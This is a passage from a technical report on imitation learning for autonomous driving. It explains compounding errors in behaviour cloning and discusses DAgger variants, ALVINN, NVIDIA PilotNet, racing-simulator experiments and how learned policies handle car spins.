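Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues show that no interactive method can do better on every problem, even if mistakes are easy to undo. DAgger can still be useful. If the candidates can only match the expert up to some fixed error rate, the quadratic term can return, as in Spencer and colleagues' hard regime. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the correction at the second step follows a simple one. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it. Similarly, a driver's tiny steering movements may be harder to copy than the habit of returning to the middle of the lane.

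Their experiments fit the theory. The learner's shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of the task for the simulated walker and an Atari game, and it grew only mildly in a simple racing game with obstacles. But they gave each learner the same type of network as its expert, so the expert's rule was learnable by design. That isn't guaranteed when the expert is a human driver.

### Steering is never exactly right

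Exact matching makes sense for a choice between left and right, but not for continuous actions such as steering angles, where turning the wheels 3.001 degrees counts as a mistake if the expert turned them 3. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple case in which n perfect examples reduce the average error to about 1/n, while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. The mistake rate ε is then 1, so the quadratic bound guarantees nothing useful. Foster and colleagues' guarantee fails for the same reason, even though their walker, which has continuous actions, did well in practice.

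For continuous actions, the size of an error matters, and so does what the system does with it. Engineers call a system exponentially stable if the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least some factor ρ < 1 per step, apart from a constant. Suppose every action is off by δ and the constant is 1. The accumulated error then never exceeds

δ(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = δ/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, that is ten times δ, no matter how long the drive is. If errors instead grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, they add up to more than 1,100 times δ after 50 steps, which is 2.5 seconds of driving at 20 decisions a second.

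Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can fail badly even if the system is stable when left alone and stable under the expert's control, because the learner's own reactions can destabilise it.

A simplified example shows how. Let x be a small error and a the correction. In one possible world the next error is 1.1x + a, and in another it is −1.1x + a. The expert stays at x = 0, so the recordings from both worlds are identical. A policy that answers with a = −1.1x removes the error completely in the first world and more than doubles it in the second, where the next error is −2.2x. Any other smooth rule also lets small errors grow in at least one of the worlds. (The formal proof uses a more complicated system that would settle down by itself.)

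Their main theorem is that, for some problems of this kind, the loss in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. At that rate, an error doubles about every 14 steps, or 0.7 seconds at 20 decisions a second. The 1.05 comes from the constructed example and does not describe cars.

The theorem covers learners whose policies are smooth, react only to the current state and, if random, add the same kind of randomness everywhere. It applies however the learner trained on the recordings, but it assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. A learner that knew this could reject every policy that makes the system unstable. Engineers know the equations of a car fairly well, but not the friction under the tyres at each moment. A car on dry road and a car on ice therefore resemble the two worlds, because recordings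 of gentle driving may look much the same on both while the right correction differs.

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested learners on their constructed system. As training went on, the error on held-out recordings fell, while the error when the learned policies controlled the system rose. Random actions eventually did better than the learned policies, because the system settles unless the controller responds to errors in the wrong way.

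For unstable systems, they prove that the loss can grow as 2^T with any method that learns only from the expert's recordings. At 20 steps a second, the loss could grow about a millionfold every second. However, the theorem requires a system with many dimensions, at least 63 for 1,200 steps, and they show that several tricks can control a one-dimensional unstable system. The equations for a car's slide have only two variables, sideslip and yaw rate. Errors do grow in a skid, but the theorem does not prove that a learner must fail in one.

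They also prove that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth in error if the expert's recordings spread smoothly over the area around the usual path and the expert reliably returns to that path.

### Fewer reactions or wider data

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) study two practices of robot engineers that get around these results. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries them out without checking the state in between. The other is adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording demonstrations.

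Chunking helps if the system is stable when left alone, even though a driver who looks at the road less often usually drives worse. In a stable system, the effects of earlier errors fade during a chunk, and the policy has fewer chances to react to them wrongly. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks keep errors from growing exponentially in such systems. This is consistent with the negative theorem for stable systems, because that theorem applies only to policies that choose every action from the current state.

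Robot arms often meet the condition, because the policy chooses a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. Cars meet it only partly. Below the limit of grip, sideslip and yaw rate settle if the driver holds the wheel still, but the position in the lane does not. At 15 metres a second, a heading error of one degree moves the car 26 centimetres sideways every second until corrected. Driving systems that plan a path and leave the steering to a separate controller are more like robot arms, as long as the controller can keep the car on the path.

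Chunking makes a self-reinforcing slide worse. In the earlier example of a drift, errors grow as e^(2t), with t in seconds. A chunk of eight actions lasts 0.4 seconds, so an error more than doubles before the policy receives its next observation of the car.

Adding random noise to the expert's actions can work even if the system is unstable when left alone, but the expert must be able to recover from limited disturbances. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recording includes the expert's corrections. The theorem about unstable systems doesn't apply here because it assumes recordings of an undisturbed expert.

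The noise does not have to push the system in every direction, because a learner's errors enter through the same controls as the noise. Noisy steering produces the kinds of deviation that wrong steering would. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that DAgger's repeated rounds are unnecessary in theory. In their simulation of a running animal, enough noise did about as well as methods with repeated rounds. On a simulated humanoid, noise worked reliably, while DAgger sometimes suffered because its early policies performed poorly. None of these tests involved a car, but developers have also used noisy steering in simulated cities.

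There must be enough noise to teach something new, but not so much that the expert can't recover. For their robot arms, Dai and colleagues look at how far the successful simulated attempts strayed and favour a range between the smallest and largest of those deviations.

### What changes when the car spins

The guarantee for adding noise assumes that the expert can recover from disturbances, but no driver can do so outside the boundary that Dallas and colleagues simulated. A car therefore needs a guarantee that applies within a limited region, and Zhang and colleagues note that versions of their results do. Inside the region, noise and expert labels can both supply useful corrections. Outside it, an error affects the rest of the drive, so u is the time remaining, and the only protection is to make the slide less likely.

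Small disturbances also leave a gap inside the region. Mild steering noise on a dry road moves the car about in its lane while all four tyres grip, so it adds recordings of the mildest grade of failure and hardly any of sliding tyres. The theorem about widely spread data requires recordings around the states the learner will visit, and recordings of nearby lane positions do not cover a car at 30 degrees of sideslip.

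The easy regime and Foster and colleagues' guarantee both require a policy that can express the expert's rule. A driver in a slide feels the car rotate and senses the grip through the wheel and seat. A policy with only a camera and a speedometer lacks some of that information, so the same inputs can call for different actions. Drivers also vary in how they catch a slide, which breaks the assumption that the expert always responds the same way.

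The growth of the loss over 1,200 steps matters less in a spin than in ordinary driving, because a spin leaves time for few decisions. If errors grow as e^(2t), a deviation of one degree reaches 30 degrees in 1.7 seconds, or 34 decisions. The formula holds only for small deviations, so a real slide would not follow it all the way. The policy has to steer roughly correctly within the first half second, and a delay of ten steps lets the error grow by a factor of 2.7.

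A spin is in one respect easier than the theorems assume, because few quantities govern it. Ten levels each of sideslip, yaw rate, speed and friction make 10,000 combinations, many of which either need no correction or leave no chance of recovery. A human or computer expert could demonstrate a correction from each of the others in a simulator.

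## Real vehicles trained with shifted camera views and human takeovers

Almost twenty years before Ross and Bagnell published their bound, engineers were creating artificial recovery examples for learning cars. They altered camera images so that the car appeared to be off course, then calculated the steering that would bring it back. Later teams let the learner drive and had an expert correct it. Both methods have worked on real vehicles, but mostly for the mildest grade of failure, in which the car is off its line but all four tyres still grip. One vehicle, a small rally car on a dirt track, was probably fast enough to slide, but its developers did not count slides or recoveries.

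### ALVINN's altered images

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated images of the road from many positions and angles (*ALVINN*, 1989). The correct output for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead, so the training data included recoveries from the start. The network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood.

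Generating the artificial road scenes took about six hours of computing, and the scenes did not always resemble the test road. A network trained only on gentle bends did badly on a sharp one. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau replaced the artificial scenes with live camera images and trained the network to copy a human driver's steering. But the driver kept to the middle of the road, so the new data contained no examples of steering back to it.

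Pomerleau's software therefore made 14 extra images from each real one. Seven showed the road as if the van were farther left and seven as if it were farther right, in steps of 25 centimetres. When a camera moves sideways, nearby ground shifts a long way across the picture and distant ground hardly moves. On flat ground, a point that appears v pixels below the horizon shifts by

shift = dv/h

pixels, where d is the sideways movement and h the height of the camera. For a camera 1.5 metres up that moves half a metre, a point 30 pixels below the horizon shifts by 10 pixels and a point 90 pixels below it by 30. The horizon stays where it is.

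Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes another version, which also rotated the view. It used random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and random rotations of up to 6 degrees. The software assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, and it labelled each altered image with the steering that would take a van displaced in this way to the same point.

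Training on live images could also make the network lose its ability to take bends after a long straight, because all its recent examples showed steering straight ahead. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 examples and replaced only 15 at a time. The software removed the ten that the network already predicted best, plus five at random to keep the driver's steering mistakes from piling up. The version with rotations instead removed old examples whose steering resembled that of the new ones, which protected the examples of rare sharp turns.

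The network needed about 50 of these cycles, which took five minutes at 4 miles per hour and covered about 540 metres of road. This gave it about 750 training examples, of which 700 were altered images. Separate networks drove the van on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour. They drove for up to half a mile, stopping where the road ended or at a difficult junction.

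The altered images did not protect against every false cue. One network learned on a dirt road with a ditch on the right and swerved from side to side when it drove the other way, with the ditch on its left. Shifting an image moves the ditch along with the road, so every altered image still had the ditch on the right.

### NVIDIA's side cameras

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, applied the idea to modern neural networks and public roads. They mounted three cameras behind the windscreen of the recording car. The left and right cameras took real images from two off-centre positions, and software generated the other shifts and all the rotations from the nearest camera's image. The software assumed that everything below the horizon was flat ground and everything above it was infinitely far away. After training, the network steered using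 only the centre camera.

By March 2016, the team had about 72 hours of driving. It discarded lane changes and turns, sampled the rest at ten images per second and included extra images of bends. It drew the size of each shift or rotation from a bell curve twice as wide as the one for human drivers' deviations. NVIDIA later put the typical human deviation at about 20 centimetres. If that figure also held in 2016, about 95 per cent of the shifts were under 80 centimetres.

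*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test that gives some evidence that the altered images mattered. Before the car was ready, the team first tried its network on a wheeled robot on a bicycle path. The robot drove a few tens of metres and drifted off. The training images had included shifts but no rotations, and the team suspected that the network could not correct its heading. After the team added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path. The test covered only one robot on one path, but it suggests that a network can learn to correct a sideways error without learning to correct an angular one.

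### One steering label, worked through

NVIDIA labeled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to its proper position and direction in two seconds. The 2016 paper gives no formula, but a cubic curve is the simplest path that meets these conditions.

Suppose the car is d = 0.5 metres to the right of the lane's centre, parallel to the lane, and travelling at 15 metres per second. In two seconds it covers L = 30 metres. Its distance from the centre after x metres should be

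y(x) = d(1 − 3x²/L² + 2x³/L³)

which starts at half a metre, ends at zero and is parallel to the lane at both ends. The curve bends most sharply at its two ends, where its curvature is

6d/L² = 6 × 0.5/900 = 1/300 per metre

The car should therefore begin a left turn with a radius of 300 metres. NVIDIA's network predicts one divided by the radius, using negative values for left turns, so the label is −0.0033. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, the front wheels turn by about half a degree. The sideways acceleration is 15²/300, or 0.75 metres per second squared, which is less than a tenth of a g.

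The car would take longer than two seconds to return to the centre, because the label for each new image allows another two seconds. If the car follows every label exactly, it is still about 10 centimetres off centre after two seconds and 2 centimetres off after three.

### What the autonomy score leaves out

Bojarski and colleagues scored the 2016 system by the share of time it could drive without help:

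autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions/elapsed seconds) × 100%

The 6 is their estimate of how many seconds a person needs to take over, re-centre the car and hand back control. Ten interventions in ten minutes give a score of 90 per cent.

The team first applied the formula in a simulator built from recorded video of about 100 miles of driving. The simulator altered each picture to match where the network had steered the car. When the car was more than a metre from the lane's centre, the simulator recorded an intervention and put the car back. On real roads, the team directly measured how long the car steered itself, which was about 98 per cent of a typical local drive. The car also covered 10 miles of a motorway without a takeover. If each takeover lasted six seconds, 98 per cent would mean one every five minutes.

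The figure from the road tests excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another. The score counts a takeover that prevents a crash the same as one that corrects a slow drift, and in the simulator a car that weaves up to 90 centimetres off centre scores 100 per cent. Because the simulator resets the car at one metre off centre, it never tests whether the network can recover from farther out. Adaptive cruise control controlled the speed in NVIDIA's early road tests, so the network did not have to learn when to ease off the throttle.

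The simulator also altered its images in the same way as the training software, so a network that had learned to exploit the resulting distortions could do well in the simulator and badly on the road.

### Leaning posts and new labels

The distortions make a lamp post lean, for example, because the software treats each point on the post as a patch of ground. It therefore treats the higher parts as farther away and moves them less. The amount of lean depends on how far the software has shifted the picture, and so does the label. A network could therefore learn to predict much of the label from the posts without using the road.

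NVIDIA first trained its newer system on the human driver's path plus altered images, and the system drove poorly on the road. Bojarski and colleagues then replaced the driver's path with the centre of the lane, as marked by people who reviewed the video. This weakens the link between distortion and label, because the driver was usually somewhat off centre before the software shifted the view. They also chose the starting camera at random, so the same final position could come with different distortions.

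The newer network predicts a path of 100 points, one metre apart, instead of a steering angle, and a separate controller follows the path. The same steering angle can produce different paths, depending on the car, the road surface and the slope across the road. An early version went about 10 kilometres between takeovers on a motorway, and by 2020 the best version averaged about 500 kilometres on highways. The team had also changed the network and collected far more data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better training in recovery.

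Simulators can draw the scene correctly from any position, so their shifted views have no leaning posts. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), a second virtual camera recorded the view from up to a metre to the side and up to 5 degrees off the car's heading. The label was still the original path along the lane's centre, measured from the displaced camera. A controller that aims for this path brings the car back, though no expert would drive back that way. According to the paper, the network learns to recover only from errors within the range of the perturbations. For real recordings, developers can now generate the displaced view with learned models of the scene.

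### A computer expert on a dirt track

DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches, does not need altered images, but the expert must be able to give the right action at any moment without being in control. As the expert, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, used a model predictive controller, a program that simulates the next two seconds of driving, picks the best sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then plans again.

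The car was a 22-kilogram, one-fifth-scale rally car on an oval dirt track about 3 metres wide and 30 metres long. The expert used satellite positioning and motion sensors that cost more than $6,000. The learner used one camera and wheel-speed sensors that cost less than $500. It chose both steering and throttle 50 times per second, so 3,000 samples cover one minute of driving.

The team trained one set of policies by behaviour cloning on the expert's drives. For DAgger, it started with the policy cloned from 3,000 samples and added three one-minute rounds. The expert controlled a random 60, 36 and then 21 per cent of the steps in these rounds, while the software recorded the expert's action at every step. Each result in the table averages three attempts to drive for one minute.

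| Policy | Training samples | Average speed (m/s) | Top speed (m/s) | Share of the minute completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | none | 6.05 | 8.14 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 3,000 | 4.97 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 6,000 | 6.02 | 8.18 | 51% |
| Behaviour cloning | 9,000 | 5.79 | 7.78 | 53% |
| Behaviour cloning | 12,000 | 5.95 | 8.01 | 69% |
| DAgger, 1 round | 6,000 | 6.02 | 7.88 | 100% |
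| DAgger, 2 rounds | 9,000 | 5.89 | 8.02 | 100% |
| DAgger, 3 rounds | 12,000 | 6.07 | 8.06 | 100% |

With equal amounts of data and similar speeds, DAgger finished every run, while cloning did not. The cloned policy with the least data also finished every run, but only because it was slow. It had larger throttle errors and smaller steering errors than the other cloned policies. With more data, cloning matched the expert's speed but steered worse, and one of these policies hit the boundary in a part of the track the expert's recordings rarely covered. Each policy had only three runs, but the pattern holds at all three of the larger data sizes.

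Pan and colleagues equate 6 metres per second to 108 kilometres per hour in a full-size car, which is five times as fast. Both speeds cover the same number of car lengths per second, but the comparison overstates the demand on tyre grip because cornering force grows with the square of speed. A full-size car on a track five times larger would need the same share of its grip at about 48 kilometres per hour.

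The experiment also gave the learner little chance to practise catching slides. The expert tried to avoid sliding because its planner penalised sideslip. When a training run was about to end in a crash, an operator stopped the car and the team left the whole run out of the data. The policies learned to stay on a slippery track at speed, but nobody tested whether they could recover from a spin.

### Why people label badly from the passenger seat

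Unlike a computer expert, a human driver needs to feel the car respond. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning Deep Neural Network Control Policies for Agile Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Pan and colleagues warn that people who label actions without controlling the car give biased and inconsistent answers. They suggest that DAgger with a human expert can be as bad as behavior cloning.

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain how this happens. If the learner has full control, the driver's wheel has no effect, so the driver cannot tell whether a correction was too large or too small. If control switches back and forth at random, the car feels slow to respond and the driver tends to over-correct. Suppose the car obeys the driver at half the steps and the learner steers straight ahead at the others. To average 3 degrees of steering, the driver has to hold 6, and the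 software records 6 as the correct answer. Over-correcting can also make the car unstable, much as it can set an aircraft swinging.

### Letting the driver take over

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives while a person watches. When the person considers the car's state unsafe, they take over, steer back to safety and return control. Only the person's driving goes into the training data, so every label comes from someone who has full control and can feel the car respond.

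Kelly and colleagues tested this on a one-way, two-lane road where the policy had to weave between stationary cars, placed about every 30 metres in one lane or the other. The policy received its position, heading, speed and distances to the lane edges and obstacles as numbers, without a camera. All the methods began with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In HG-DAgger, all the added labels came from takeovers, so recoveries made up almost half of the final data, compared with about one part in eight million in the estimate from US traffic.

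In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than behavioral cloning or DAgger. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds. By the fifth round, the car followed the human's commands at only about 44 per cent of steps. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag in the controls spoiled the human's labels, but they did not test this separately.

Kelly and colleagues then trained and tested policies on a real car with virtual obstacles. In roughly a kilometre of driving each, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one virtual car, the DAgger policy left the road once and hit one car, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They caution that this is too little data for firm conclusions. A policy that left the road once per kilometre on average would still stay on it for a given kilometre about 37 per cent of the time. The cloned policy's six departures are harder to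 attribute to chance, though they come from a single trained policy on five arrangements of obstacles.

In another simulated test, the learner was a group of neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold based on the uncertainty at the moments when people had taken over. The trained policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started from positions below the threshold, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 from positions above it. Some of the higher-uncertainty positions were presumably harder for any driver, but the gap suggests that takeovers had taught the policy to recover mainly from familiar positions.

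A later method, *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), uses estimates of novelty and risk to determine automatically when a person should take over, so the person doesn't have to watch constantly.

### The same picture with sliding tyres

Altering an image changes where the car appears to be, but not what the tyres are doing. If a car is travelling at 15 metres per second with its nose pointing 5 degrees to the left of the lane, the two-second rule from the worked example gives a right turn with a radius of 86 metres, for which the front wheels turn by about 2 degrees. The sideways acceleration is about 0.27 g, within the range where a car on dry road responds normally.

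A camera could record the same picture in the middle of a spin, when the car might be rotating quickly to the left with its rear tyres past their peak grip. Steering right would still be correct, but 2 degrees would do almost nothing. The safety controller that Dallas and colleagues simulated turned the wheels to about 38 degrees to stop a spin. A policy that sees one image at a time cannot distinguish these cases. A yaw-rate sensor would help, but the altered images would still supply no examples of how to recover from the spin, because their labels assume that the tyres grip.

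Larger shifts and rotations would not fix this. They would add distortion, and their labels would still assume normal grip. If they were large enough, the return would require more grip than the road offers. Under the two-second rule at 15 metres per second, a shift of 3.3 metres already requires half a g.

Takeovers could record real slides, but a good supervisor usually acts well before one begins. Kelly and colleagues say that their method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. In the earlier example of a slide, an error grew about sevenfold in a second, so a supervisor who needs a second to react would take over a much worse slide than the one they noticed. A policy trained on an attentive supervisor's takeovers would instead learn to avoid skids. This may prevent more crashes than training in counter-steering would, but the policy would have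 no examples to copy once the rear of the car has slid out.

A team could ask supervisors to wait until the car is sliding on a wet, empty test surface before taking over. They would start with the front wheels at whatever angle the learner had left them, and would need skill and some luck to recover in a way worth copying.

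## Experiments in racing simulators

Simulated crashes hurt no one, so researchers can let a learner fail repeatedly and count how often it does. Several teams have done this in racing games. Most measured whether the car stayed on the track or finished a lap, and few recorded what happened after the tyres lost grip. The clearest published example of a spin comes from a simple game, and the policy that avoided it steered more gently, so it never had to recover.

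### Why more clean laps did not help

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a game similar to Mario Kart. They kept the kart's speed fixed, so the policy only had to steer. Five times a second, the policy calculated the steering as a weighted sum of the colour values in a game image of 25 by 19 pixels. A human expert gave the correct joystick position for each image. The track floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point, and the game then put it back in the middle of the track. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off.

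One lap supplied about 1,000 examples, or 200 seconds of driving. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to correct the learner's mistakes. With DAgger, the car almost never fell off the track after only five rounds, or about 5,000 examples. With SMILe, an earlier method of Ross and Bagnell's that switches at random between policies from successive rounds, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In theory, cloning should struggle on this kind of problem, because a weighted sum of pixels cannot copy a person exactly.

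The kart had to recover on its own only while it was still on the track. If it fell off, the game put it back. The number of falls doesn't show whether the kart ever slid.

Ross and colleagues ran a second test in the platform game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right next to one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger learned to get free because its own runs reached those positions. But its early runs also produced many near-identical examples of Mario stuck in one place. Ross and colleagues suspect that this is why DAgger did slightly better when the expert made half the decisions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. Mario then travelled an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 without this help, on stages about 4,200 long. A car that spins into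 a wall and stays there would fill a dataset with useless examples in the same way.

### A classifier that calls the expert

DAgger requires the expert to label every state the learner reaches, which is a lot of work if the expert is a person. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, in which a second network predicts when the policy needs help. They tested it in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, but made the task closer to motorway driving by painting lanes on the tracks, adding 40 other cars and keeping speeds below about 50 miles per hour. The expert was a rule-based controller that had access to the positions of the other cars. The learner chose a steering angle and whether to brake from a camera image alone.

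The second network, the safety classifier, uses features that the policy has already extracted from the image. Zhang and Cho trained it to call a state unsafe if the squared difference between the policy's steering and the expert's exceeded 0.0025. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so this is a difference of 0.05, or 5 per cent of full lock. After the initial cloning, about 22 per cent of the training examples were over the limit. Each round then went as follows:

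1. The policy drives as long as the classifier predicts a small difference.
2. When the classifier predicts a large one, the expert takes over, and the software saves the images and the expert's actions.
3. Engineers add only these saved examples to the data and retrain both networks.

The expert is idle whenever the classifier trusts the policy. HG-DAgger later used the same arrangement with a person deciding when to take over.

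Zhang and Cho trained on seven tracks and tested on three others, for up to three laps each, stopping the car as soon as it left the track. The cloned policy drove poorly on its own. With the classifier and the expert as backup, it drove perfectly, and the expert was in control 7 per cent of the time on empty tracks and 11 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without the expert. Ordinary DAgger added the same number of new examples in each round (30,000, 30,000 and 10,000), drawn at random from up to 390,000. It improved more slowly, so the choice of examples mattered as well as their number.

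The classifier predicts disagreement about steering, which is only a rough measure of danger. It ignores braking, and a 5 per cent difference in steering matters much more near the limit of grip than on a slow straight. The images it flagged mostly showed other cars or the start of a sharp bend, so it often called on the expert before anything had gone wrong. Zhang and Cho also tried a classifier that predicts disagreement one second ahead, with similar results. The experiment included no skids, where the extra second would matter most.

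*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes DAgger on a physical vehicle, with a filter that changes the learner's commands when they would be unsafe. The filter intervened repeatedly in the first round and almost never by the fifth. Such a filter makes it practical to let a real car learn from its own driving, but it also prevents the slides from which the car could learn to recover.

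### A spin after two perfect drives

The spin described at the start of this report happened in Car Racing, a game in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments for learning programs. The car has rear-wheel drive, and each attempt takes place on a new winding track. Its score is

reward = 1000N − 0.1T

where N is the share of the track that the car covers within 1,000 time steps and T is the number of steps it takes. The researcher's 200 clean drives averaged 913.5 points, which works out at 865 steps.

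Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to clone small samples of these drives. To avoid the difficulties of vision, they gave it the coordinates and angles of the visible pieces of track instead of images. They also gave it the car's speed, its steering position, a gyroscope reading and signals from the wheels. The gyroscope directly measured how fast the car was rotating, which the camera-only policies of the previous section lacked, but the network had no examples of what to do when the car was rotating fast.

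In the published example, the network trained on two drives steers too sharply while accelerating, and the car spins off the track into a state that Zhu and colleagues call unrecoverable. They don't say whether an expert could have recovered from it, so it may have been unrecoverable only for that network.

In the two demonstration drives, the researcher never steered hard while accelerating hard. Following this rule would have prevented the spin, but the drives showed it only implicitly, and many policies could fit the recorded actions and still break the rule in other situations. More demonstrations would rule out some of these policies. In the published examples from networks trained on ten drives, cars cut corners or run wide, but none spins.

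The experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that cloning perfect drives can produce a spin, but not how often, because they did not count the spins. They attribute part of the large variation among the networks trained on two drives to loss of control. Most of the incomplete laps occurred because cars cut corners and missed some pieces of track.

### Driving advice as program code

Zhu and colleagues' remedy was to add the missing rule in words. The researcher wrote a page of driving advice, including an instruction to steer less as speed rises. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, turned the advice into a small program with adjustable numbers, and training on the demonstrations set the numbers. The program calculates steering as

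steering = w × (target heading − current heading) × (1 − speed)

where w is one of the adjustable numbers and a speed of 1 is the top of the scale. At a speed of 0.2 the last factor is 0.8, and at 0.9 it is 0.1. For the same error in heading, the car therefore turns its wheels one-eighth as far at the higher speed. In the corner where the network spun, the program stayed on the track after training on the same two drives.

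The table gives the average score and its standard deviation over 100 random tracks. The programs trained on ten drives.

| Driver | Reward |
|---|---|
| Researcher | 913.5 ± 10.9 |
| Program by GPT-4o | 921.6 ± 10.3 |
| Program by a person, from the same advice | 922.0 ± 7.9 |
| Program by GPT-4o, random initial numbers | 824.4 ± 79.9 |

A score of 921.6 corresponds to about 784 steps, so the program was about 9 per cent faster than the researcher it learned from. The network, trained on the same drives, scored significantly lower despite having 200 times as many adjustable numbers. GPT-4o normally set each of the program's initial numbers to match a statement such as "the sharper the corner, the lower the speed". Without this help, training often ended with a worse driver (last row).

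Zhu and colleagues also added random noise to the commands of policies trained without it. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.2 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, the program kept about 65 per cent of its reward, or roughly 600 points. A car that used all 1,000 steps would have to cover about 70 per cent of the track to score that. The network's score fell much further. According to Zhu and colleagues, the program did better partly because it kept closer to the centre line, as advised, and so had more room for error on both sides.

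This is evidence that the program can prevent spins, but nobody started it in a spin to test recovery, and its formula suggests that it would recover badly. It would steer in the right direction, because it always turns the nose towards the target heading, but it would counter-steer least when the car was fastest. At a speed of 0.9, it would respond to a 40-degree error no more strongly than to a 5-degree error at 0.2. Steering less at high speed keeps the car out of a spin, but the program would need an exception to this rule to recover from one. It also ignores the gyroscope, because the advice given to GPT-4o was that only speed and heading mattered.

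### Practice scored by resemblance to humans

A learner can also find its own way back to familiar states if it can practise and something tells it when it has returned. Adversarial imitation learning supplies that signal from demonstrations. A network called the discriminator receives pairs of states and actions, some from human drivers and some from the learner, and estimates the probability D that a pair came from a human. The learner's reward at each step is

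reward = −log(1 − D)

which is 0.11 if D is 0.1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 2.3 if it is 0.9. The learner tries to maximise its total future reward. If it slides wide into a place where no human ever drove, it earns little until it gets back, so it has a reason to return even though no human showed it how. Cloning gives a policy no such reason.

The method needs a great deal of practice, and in racing it tends to produce shaky steering. Weaver, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *BeTAIL*, tested it in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, starting the car at a lower speed than the human driver's. The adversarial policy steered back and forth, the car's heading swung with the steering, and the policy lost control and hit the corner. Weaver and colleagues think humans act on a memory of the last few moments, which a policy based only on the present cannot reproduce.

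Their solution combines a cloned model that has a memory with a small correction learned through practice. First, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 49 laps by 49 expert players, or about 1.6 hours of driving. The transformer picks each action from the states of the last half second. They then froze it, so that further training could not change it, and added a second network trained by adversarial imitation. The car's action is

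a = â + clip(ã, −α, α)

where â is the transformer's action, ã is the correction, and the clip keeps the correction between −α and α. For the main test, α was 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The front wheels can turn 30 degrees either way, so the second network could change the steering by at most 1.5 degrees at each of its ten decisions a second.

The second network trained for 8 million steps, or 222 hours of simulated driving. With 20 cars running at once, this took about 25 hours. In the comparison below, reinforcement learning used a conventional reward instead of the discriminator's, adding points for progress along the track and subtracting them for leaving it. The success rates cover the last million steps of training.

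| Method | Laps finished | Lap time (s) | Average change in steering per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeTAIL | 100% | 129.2 | 0.8° |
| Frozen transformer, correction trained on conventional reward | 94.2% | 135.3 | 0.7° |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.5% | 131.2 | 5.3° |
| Human players | not given | 121.5 | 0.4° |

The table omits the adversarial policy without a transformer, which eventually reached low lap times but finished less reliably than BeTAIL. The frozen transformer finished some laps by itself, but slowly. When Weaver and colleagues moved it to another track, it finished none, but a correction of up to 3 degrees was enough for it to finish. With no effective limit on the correction, the car lapped faster, but the back-and-forth steering returned.

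Each car had 500 seconds to complete a lap that took about 130, so it could spin, rejoin and still count as a success. A perfect success rate therefore does not show that no car spun. Because the correction is limited, it is better suited to removing small errors before they become slides than to catching a slide. If the transformer steers 10 degrees into the corner while the tail slides out, the second network can reduce that only to 8.5 degrees, when the car may need full lock the other way.

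Changing the tyres is another way to test how a racing policy handles grip. A transformer trained with the wrong type of tyre did slightly worse than one trained with the right type, but it still sped up learning. *A Probabilistic Framework for Imitating Human Race Driver Behavior* (2020) describes a similar test, in which the imitator drove a car with reduced grip on several tracks. The simulator calculates the force at each tyre and allows both oversteer and understeer. Tests like these show whether a policy can stay within a new grip limit, but they do not start the car beyond it.

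### Routes back from recordings alone

BeTAIL needs hundreds of hours of practice in an accurate simulator. Two other methods, RECO and CCIL, are designed to derive recoveries from the demonstrations themselves.

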